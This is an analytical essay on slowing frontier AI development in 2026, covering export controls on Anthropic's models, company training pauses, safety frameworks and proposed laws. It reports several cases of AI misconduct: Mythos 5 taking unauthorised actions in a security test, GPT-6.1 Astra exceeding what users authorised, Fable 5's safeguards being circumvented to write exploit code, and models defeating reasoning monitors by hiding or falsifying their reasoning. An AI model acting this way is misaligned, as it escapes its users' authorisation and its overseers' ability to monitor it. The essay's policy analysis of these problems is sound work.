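Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government imposed export controls on it and on Claude Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported a two-week interruption, while Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions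 on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported about three weeks. Anthropic's dates support the longer figure, since the controls lasted from 12 June to 30 June and general access returned on 1 July. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved it on 26 June.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a better filter, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's tests suggested that the original failure had given attackers little they couldn't already get, because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find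 the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, but if that conclusion is right, the suspension gave the public very little protection.

OpenAI faced a similar obstacle before launching its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices asked the company to restrict the model to government-approved partners, the first time the government had made such a request before a release. Officials worried that foreign militaries or intelligence services could use advanced models to find flaws in software, according to DW. From 26 June, about 20 companies had access. OpenAI cooperated but objected that the arrangement kept its best tools from cyber defenders and other users, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

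The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the model, and OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the government. A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed permission and said release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had described its restriction as voluntary, in contrast to the order against Anthropic. No publicly reported result from the 13 days led to a change in the model, so it is hard to say what they achieved beyond giving officials more time to examine it.

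Both interventions applied mainly to customers, although the order on Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Neither stopped a company from training its next model. The AI Futures essay therefore cites them as examples of a policy that widens the gap between the models companies have internally and those available to the public.

#### The summer training pauses and the Astra models

After the break-ins became public, the companies delayed training too. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August following the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) noted that Anthropic had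 previously said it would not need to pause if it followed its own safety rules. The pauses probably overlapped, which would have limited how far either company fell behind the other.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September, only weeks after its training pause. The pause does not show how long the release was delayed, because a company can test a finished model while other training is paused.

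Jain told CBS News that there was a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised task and "avoiding laziness" when it hits an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, but too willing to go beyond what users had authorised. A test that measured only how many tasks it finished could have made this fault look like an improvement.

OpenAI deferred only the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though it had separately paused training of its most capable models a few days earlier. The deferral kept a flawed model from OpenAI's customers, but it did not stop publicly available AI from improving, because rivals brought out new models before OpenAI offered a replacement. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Google followed on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon, which it says ranks first on an index of coding agents (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*,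 2026).

### Anthropic's four measures of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei described four separate measures at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* keeps them apart:

- Anthropic postponed pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests.
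- It delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting the model's use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt.

Anthropic's six-week delay applies to a model it has not begun to pretrain, and its pause in releases has no fixed end. Some reports merged the two. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, opened by describing a six-week delay to the release of Anthropic's latest model, though the article's longer quotation from Amodei makes the distinction clear. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, pointed out that current models remain on sale.

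The pause in releases guards against misuse by customers, and the limits on internal deployment guard against unauthorised actions by the model. Postponing pretraining also guards against theft, because thieves cannot steal weights that do not exist yet. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing software from outside suppliers with its own. It is also improving its training data and moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. A hundred people working for six weeks would contribute a substantial amount of labour, roughly 12 years, but Amodei has said he will extend the delay if the results are not good enough by January.

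He says no incident prompted the postponement, whereas most other delays in 2026 followed a worrying test result, a break-in or government pressure. It is the only delay that came before the model existed, so only it could protect against every later danger from that model. But Anthropic can't use the time to study the model, as it could if the model were finished.

The 14-day wait comes closest to addressing the concern in the AI Futures essay, since it delays the use of a model to build its successors. How much it slows research depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which Anthropic can still use during the wait. As an invented example, suppose a company finishes a frontier model every six weeks and each one makes its research 20% faster than the last. Using the old model for the first two of those weeks would reduce research output by about 6%. If the new model doubled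 the speed of research, the loss would be about 17%. The wait therefore slows research most after a capability jump, when there is most reason to study a model first, but even then the company keeps most of the speed-up.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. If six more generations of Claude brought AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, he argues, six such waits would delay that moment by at most 84 days, and by less if anyone made progress while waiting. Amodei wants a law requiring waits of 60 to 90 days but will not impose them on Anthropic alone. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do.

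Anthropic's measures may also widen the internal-public gap. After 14 days, its researchers can use a new model to help develop the next one, while the public has to wait until the misuse classifiers are good enough, which could take months. By the standard of the AI Futures essay, Anthropic has put the longer wait on public release, the less important stage. Anthropic could answer that attackers can do serious harm with current models, whereas research is not yet fully automated, but this answer becomes weaker as its models do more of the research.

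#### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The blog makes the same complaint about the 14 days, because Anthropic draws the line between safety and capabilities research and has not promised to publish records of which projects used the new model.

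Some evidence suggests that the postponement is real. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic told prospective investors in an October document that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. The blogger believes the company did postpone something, since false statements in such a document carry legal risks. But the disclosure also means that Anthropic had made the decision at least a month before Amodei presented it in his essay, which he published 11 days after the company's shares began trading.

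Evaluators inside the company could settle many of these doubts. Johnson reports that staff from METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have access described as similar to an employee's. They could check computer records to see when pretraining started and what a new model did in its first 14 days. But their access has limits. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes these limits to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. A company would want to protect records of how it trains its next model for the same reason.

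The pause in releases is easier to monitor because outsiders can see whether Anthropic releases a new model, but they could still dispute whether it is pausing. Amodei said the pause was recent but gave no starting date, and Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks before his essay. Scripps News also noted that the company had kept releasing models in recent months. If no new models appear, Anthropic might be holding them back, or it might have none ready to sell.

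### How much time one company's delay can buy

A company that delays alone can keep a new ability from the public only until its delay ends or a rival offers the same thing, whichever comes first. If the company has a three-month lead, a six-week delay postpones public access by six weeks, but a six-month delay postpones it by only three months.

Amodei estimates that a lead among the top American companies seldom exceeds a few months and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months, WPXI reported. He has reasons to favour these figures, since a narrow lead makes Anthropic's six weeks look more generous. Other evidence suggests that they are plausible on average but hide large differences between abilities. Moonshot AI nearly tied with GPT-6 Astra on one general index, which suggests a much shorter lag on that measure. Kimi K2.7 could already find the flaws that led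 to Fable 5's suspension, so there was no lead in that ability.

The lead was probably longer for the abilities behind the Mythos jump. At the end of June, four months after its staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic still claimed that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. No independent comparison confirms this, but if it is true, rivals had not made the 15-week delay pointless by catching up. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably used up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company with a lead of that size can keep it through one such delay but not through several, unless its rivals slow down too.

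A delay may also gain more time than rivals' current lag behind the leader suggests, because some of them stay close by training on the leader's outputs. If the leader keeps a model private, those rivals have to reproduce the advance themselves.

The leading American companies could delay longer if they did so together. The limit would be how far Chinese developers lag behind them, which Amodei estimates at six to 12 months, instead of the few months that separate the American companies from one another. A delay that long would let Chinese developers roughly catch up, which is why Amodei wants China to join an agreement and why opponents such as Sacks reject a pause.

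A three-month lead over the nearest rival would give a company time for the 20 business days of outside evaluation in the European code of practice and the eight weeks of laboratory work in Hong and colleagues' biology trial, but not for the further months before that trial's results were published. With a one-month lead, a company acting alone has time for the outside evaluation and little else.

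## What developers and regulators can do when capability jumps

A rule that binds every developer can impose a longer delay than one company could sustain alone. Any delay rule, whether a company or a legislature writes it, must specify what triggers the delay, which stage of a model's development or use it stops, what evidence ends it, who decides, and what happens if the tests are unfinished at the deadline. People argue least about that last question, although tests are most likely to run late after a capability jump.

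### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of themselves

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the April 2025 version, a model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal safety group advises the company's leaders, who make the decisions. OpenAI may relax these requirements if a competitor releases a similarly risky model without comparable safeguards, but must announce the change.

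Altman said in September 2026 that such frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, not on what happens while a company builds them, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He offered OpenAI's safety cases for major reinforcement learning runs as one way to fill that gap.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause training if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The company removed the pledge in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace of development. It now relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports, which inform outsiders but can't hold a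 model back by themselves.

| Choice | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "High" or "Critical" ability in three named fields | Capability thresholds, including one for the pace of AI progress |
| Stage | Release at "High", development too at "Critical", and major reinforcement learning runs | Release and internal use, with a pause in training only if the company has a significant lead |
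| Evidence that ends the wait | Safeguards that leaders judge sufficient, or a safety case for a training run | Safeguards and a risk assessment that leaders judge sufficient |
| Who decides | Company leaders | Company leaders |
| Unfinished tests | Leaders decide | Leaders decide, though the 14-day wait before research use ends on schedule |

Both companies now let outside evaluators in, but neither has announced that an evaluator can veto a release.

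Neither framework requires a delay just because a model is more capable than expected. When Mythos Preview was well above the trend, Anthropic chose to hold it back. A company that wanted jumps to trigger a delay automatically could record a forecast before training and delay deployment if the finished model beat it by a set margin. On Epoch AI's index, where the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, a margin of five points would equal roughly four months of unexpected progress. Individual scores are uncertain by a few points, so a much smaller margin would produce false alarms. Even a well-chosen margin would miss a model with one unexpected new ability but an ordinary average score.

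### Widening access in steps

A company can release a model with unexpected abilities in steps, limiting who uses it, which abilities they can use or how long it works before a person checks it. The company then waits briefly before each expansion of access and proceeds only if the model passes the test set for that step.

The size of each step determines how many failures the company risks. If users complete *n* tasks without a serious failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3/*n* at 95% confidence. If the next stage covers *k* times as many tasks, the company should expect at most about

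(3 ÷ *n*) × (*k* × *n*) = 3*k* failures

Widening access tenfold risks up to about 30 failures and widening it threefold risks up to nine, whether the earlier stage covered a thousand tasks or a million. Going from 1,000 tasks to a million takes three tenfold steps or seven threefold ones. If each step lasts two weeks, the threefold steps take eight weeks longer in total.

Nine failures may be tolerable if an agent posts its results on the wrong website, but even one is too many if the model helps someone spread a pathogen. For such hazards, the company should keep the ability disabled for everyone until it has tested the safeguards. The calculation also assumes that later users behave like earlier ones, but criminals are unlikely to join a trial for vetted customers.

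### A shared limit on training

In the essay that disclosed OpenAI's loss figures, Pachocki proposed that all developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a sufficient advance, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model can defeat current monitors by hiding or falsifying that reasoning.

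Developers can predict loss, so a company could know before starting a training run that the run would cross the limit, though it usually can't predict whether the run would produce a particular dangerous ability. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, giving a personal view quoted by thezvi, thinks perplexity is a much better basis for limits than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

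A developer could stay within a limit on loss and still build a far more capable model through later training. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to detect that. He wants an industry standard to specify the first limit and the milestones for exceeding it, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might start. Someone would also have to judge whether a new monitor met the milestone, and companies with idle supercomputers would press for approval. Under his proposal, the limit would stay in place by default until the monitor was approved.

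Eight days later, OpenAI published an essay under Altman's and Brockman's names that combines two principles. The first is that developers should show sufficient safeguards before each capability threshold, which resembles Pachocki's proposal. The second would limit how much smarter than people AI may become, though the limit could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable.

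A model could therefore pass every safety test and still exceed the limit on how intelligent a model may be built. Only a decision to raise the limit, not more testing, could change that. Altman and Brockman say society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they don't name an institution to make the decision.

Perplexity has been called the closest approximation of a model's IQ, but it can't measure how far a model is ahead of people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were already worse than small language models at predicting the next token. A capability limit set relative to human performance would need tests based on work that both people and models can do.

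Companies that agree to hold back together may break competition law. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*, and Congress has been considering legal protection for companies that work together on safety. Altman thinks companies can start without waiting for that protection. A joint promise not to train a model would be legally riskier than publishing loss figures, which OpenAI did without needing anyone's agreement.

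Securities law is another obstacle. thezvi wants Anthropic to publish comparable figures but acknowledges this may be difficult before 14 December, because the newly listed company is in a "quiet period" that restricts what it can tell investors.

### What the law allows in December 2026

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires developers to get approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Governments' power to intervene after a release varies widely.

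| Law or agreement | What it requires | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Risk assessments, model evaluations and incident reports for the most capable models | Yes, but the European Commission does not approve models in advance |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, a report on each new frontier model and incident reports | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, from 1 January 2027 | No |
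| Illinois's SB 315 | Disclosure by frontier developers | No |
| US export controls | Compliance with limits on foreign access | Yes, in effect |
| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Nothing, since early government access is voluntary | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors, by promise only | No |

The European Commission has the clearest power to stop a model. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, demand that a company reduce a serious risk, and require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have agreed to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable, though they judge that themselves.

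The European Commission has to find a reason before it can act, and a developer can sell its model in the meantime. The Commission's powers apply mainly to models on the European market, so a company can train a model in California and use it there largely outside the Commission's authority.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A company that reports an alarming jump in capability is still allowed to release the model. But the law requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the developer promised in that framework to hold back an untested model, releasing it would break the law.

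thezvi points out a way round this. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the promises it makes to the public are not necessarily the ones California can enforce. The penalty is also trivial for a company valued at about $1.5 trillion. California still has room to strengthen the law in practice. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with many co-authors, considers how the state's choices in implementing it could affect AI governance elsewhere.

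New York's law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York measures as transparency bills. The public can learn from these measures that a jump has happened, but none of them makes an official responsible for deciding whether the model may be released.

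The federal arrangements are voluntary. Trump's June order directed agencies to let developers share a model with the government for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News reported on it in September (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). After the September accord, the White House's SI Force told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The accord sets no penalty for missing the deadline.

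The government nevertheless took a model off the market in June by using export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) seems to have tested the model days earlier, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the test findings had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president. Developers had no published threshold to plan around and no test they could pass to end the restriction. Opponents of a formal approval process have to compare it with this kind of intervention as well as with a free market.

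### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's November essay proposes a law for companies at the frontier. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) set out its five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
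2. Government agencies or licensed third parties test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. The authorities can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at banks.
4. After a large gain in capability, a company waits 60 to 90 days before using the new model to make its successors more capable. Safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency can extend the wait.
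5. An agency can block the training or deployment of a model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

In June, Anthropic asked for mandatory outside testing and an agency that could block or withdraw models. In November, Amodei proposed extending these requirements to training and internal use, where the break-ins of 2026 had shown that harm could begin.

The waiting period is the only part of the plan that a jump in capability triggers. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor because it would give people time to study each model before using it to help build the next one. The wait delays only research, so a company could still sell the model during that time unless another rule prohibited it.

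Over the six generations of models in Häggström's example, waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days instead of 84, if each generation were enough of an advance to trigger the rule. A company might avoid the trigger by building a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. An agency could prevent this by measuring the gain over a fixed period, such as six months, instead of from one model to the next.

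Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds. He would leave them to an agency such as CAISI, which can at least revise them faster than Congress can amend a law. But much of his plan allows deployment unless the agency acts to extend a wait or block a model. If the agency lacked the staff to examine a model in 90 days, the company could go ahead.

thezvi supports the plan but worries that companies could satisfy its letter. He doesn't know how anyone would specify a risk report that a company determined to game it would find difficult to write. He also asks who would audit the reports and who would decide whether they were good enough.

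Until Congress acts, Anthropic can change its mind. thezvi quotes the company's share prospectus, in which Anthropic writes that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### A review with a deadline

On 10 November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to powerful models before first releasing them or after substantially modifying them. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model and could take 30 more. A company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it if the government had not finished in time.

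Sixty days is more time than any outside evaluator had with the recent models whose testing times are public. But Hong and colleagues' biology trial would barely fit, leaving four days to recruit volunteers and analyse the results. If a jump in capability required new tests, the government would often run out of time.

The bill is also limited to serious cyber threats and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. GPT-6.1 Astra's main fault, exceeding what users had authorised, would not clearly fall within the review. The review would not stop a company from using a model for its own research either.

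The deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides. It may also produce fewer rushed approvals than the FDA's deadlines appear to have, because the NSA would not have to approve a model just to meet the date. But the public could get a model that nobody had finished reviewing, and the developer would benefit from any government delay. A better version would pause the countdown while a developer was late in handing over information.

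Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would take the opposite approach and create a full licensing system, in which no advanced model could go on sale without approval. Hashim and colleagues count it among three serious frontier bills. The others are the SAFE AI Act, which is a discussion draft, and the revised FRONTIER Act, which is the least prescriptive. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models.

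None of the three would override stronger state laws. In July, by contrast, the original FRONTIER Act would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Representative Sam Liccardo's proposal would reward safe practices with legal protection instead of forbidding release. CAISI would identify the industry's best safety practices for a given type of risk, and models that met them would be protected from liability under state law for that type of risk. CAISI would raise the standard as practices improved. This approach would work better for familiar dangers than for a capability jump, because the industry has no best practice for a hazard it has just discovered. Amodei opposes letting compliance protect companies from liability, because a company that followed every rule could then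 escape responsibility for carelessness.

Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Senate figure is four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override him.

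### Objections to binding rules

A regulator may not be able to do the safety testing. CAISI has some of the strongest technical staff in Washington, but the UK AI Security Institute has almost six times its funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. In June the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Private evaluators could take on some of the testing, but Gottheimer says they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

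Congress could fix part of this with money, perhaps by charging frontier developers for their reviews, but developing the tests and training the testers would still take time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a federal plan from OpenAI for giving far more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring models, defining thresholds or setting up the bodies that assess them. If a legislature grants the power to block deployment before building those bodies, the result will be either arbitrary decisions or long queues.

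The evaluators may also be too close to the companies. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that people and organisations tied to Anthropic by money, friendship or marriage would end up controlling the whole industry. It goes too far in treating a broad social network as proof of control, but few people can evaluate frontier models, and many of them have worked with the leading developers. A law could require evaluators to disclose financial ties and let the agency, rather than the developer, choose who examines each model, though such rules would further shrink the pool of evaluators.

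According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI and not at all about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Amodei does ask for a defined procedure before an agency blocks a model. A good procedure would include published reasons and a quick appeal to a court, neither of which Anthropic had when it suspended Fable 5.

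Le Pogam also thinks that rules written for companies with large legal teams would keep newcomers out. Anthropic's June proposal would apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If a law keeps both the computing and financial conditions, Hot Air's earlier complaint about the low computing threshold is much weaker, because a small developer could cross that threshold and remain exempt. But startups dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden, according to Lawfare, a site about law and national security. Regulators would have to check what small companies spend on compliance.

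Deferring deployment mostly disadvantages the leading developer. If a rule holds back only models well beyond the existing frontier, a newcomer that is catching up can keep releasing models while the leader waits. Audit and reporting requirements are more likely than waiting periods to entrench large companies.

Outsiders may be unable to verify the measurements that trigger a rule. A company could report a misleadingly low loss, train on the text meant to test its model, or choose which version of the model to measure. An embedded evaluator could reduce the first two problems by running the test itself, using text kept secret from the company. Comparing companies is harder, though thezvi thinks it would be enough at first to track how the loss changes within each company's family of models. Regulators could use that to notice a jump, but not to decide whether two rivals had reached the same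 limit.

Finally, foreign developers may ignore the rules. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to preserve American dominance and shut China out of AI governance. In June, OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026). Neither the American nor the Chinese government is likely to accept binding limits from such a body soon.

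AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that beginning with domestic regulation may be good. If Chinese developers trail by six to 12 months, the upper end of Amodei's estimate, a 90-day halt in all work would use up a quarter to half of the American lead. His waiting period would use less, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Pachocki, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), says the best argument for training smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, but that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

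### One jump under two rules

Suppose that on 1 March a company finishes a model that is far better than expected at finding software flaws and, more surprisingly, at designing proteins. It submits the model for review that day. The evaluator already has cybersecurity tests and finishes them within a month, but it has no suitable test for protein design, and building and running one takes 100 days.

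Under an approval rule, the company can't sell the model until the evaluator approves it. Under a deadline rule, the company can sell the model unless the evaluator blocks it within 30 days, with one 30-day extension allowed.

| Date | Approval rule | Deadline rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Review begins | Review begins |
| 31 March | Cybersecurity tests are complete, and the company waits | Cybersecurity tests are complete, and the evaluator extends the review |
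| 30 April | The company still waits | The company may release the model |
| 9 June | The company releases the model if it passes the protein test | The public has had the model for 40 days when the result arrives |

If the model passes, the approval rule has kept it from the public for 40 more days. At the $2 billion a month in the earlier invented example, that delay costs the public about $2.7 billion.

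If there is a hazard, the two rules lead to different outcomes only when the new test would find it, because both would miss anything else. The earlier figures for a jump that testers can handle were an 8% chance of a hazard and a 40% chance of finding it, which together give a 3.2% chance that the test would find a hazard. If that hazard would do $500 billion of damage, a 3.2% chance of it is an expected loss of $16 billion, ignoring the chance that a rival causes the same harm.

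If the company publishes the weights on 30 April, the result on 9 June comes too late to recall them, so the approval rule prevents the full $16 billion in damage and is clearly better. If the company hosts the model and withdraws it on 9 June, the approval rule prevents only the damage done in those 40 days. If that is a tenth of the total, or $1.6 billion, the deadline rule is better. The approval rule is better if more than a sixth of the damage would happen before withdrawal, as it might if someone had already obtained a pathogen design.

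Each rule also gives someone a reason to delay. Under the deadline rule, the company gains if the evaluator starts late. Under the approval rule, officials may keep asking for more tests, because the public will blame them for a disaster but is less likely to notice that a useful model arrived late. With published weights, the approval rule remains worthwhile in this example only if the evaluator finishes within eight months of 30 April. Under either rule, the company can use the model internally from 1 March, and by June it may be training a successor that the review doesn't cover.

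A limited release would improve the approval rule. If vetted users could use the hosted model from 30 April with the protein abilities switched off, and received three quarters of its benefit, the extra 40 days would cost about $0.7 billion instead of $2.7 billion. That is less than the $1.6 billion of harm the rule is expected to prevent, so waiting for the protein test would be worthwhile even though the company could withdraw the model.
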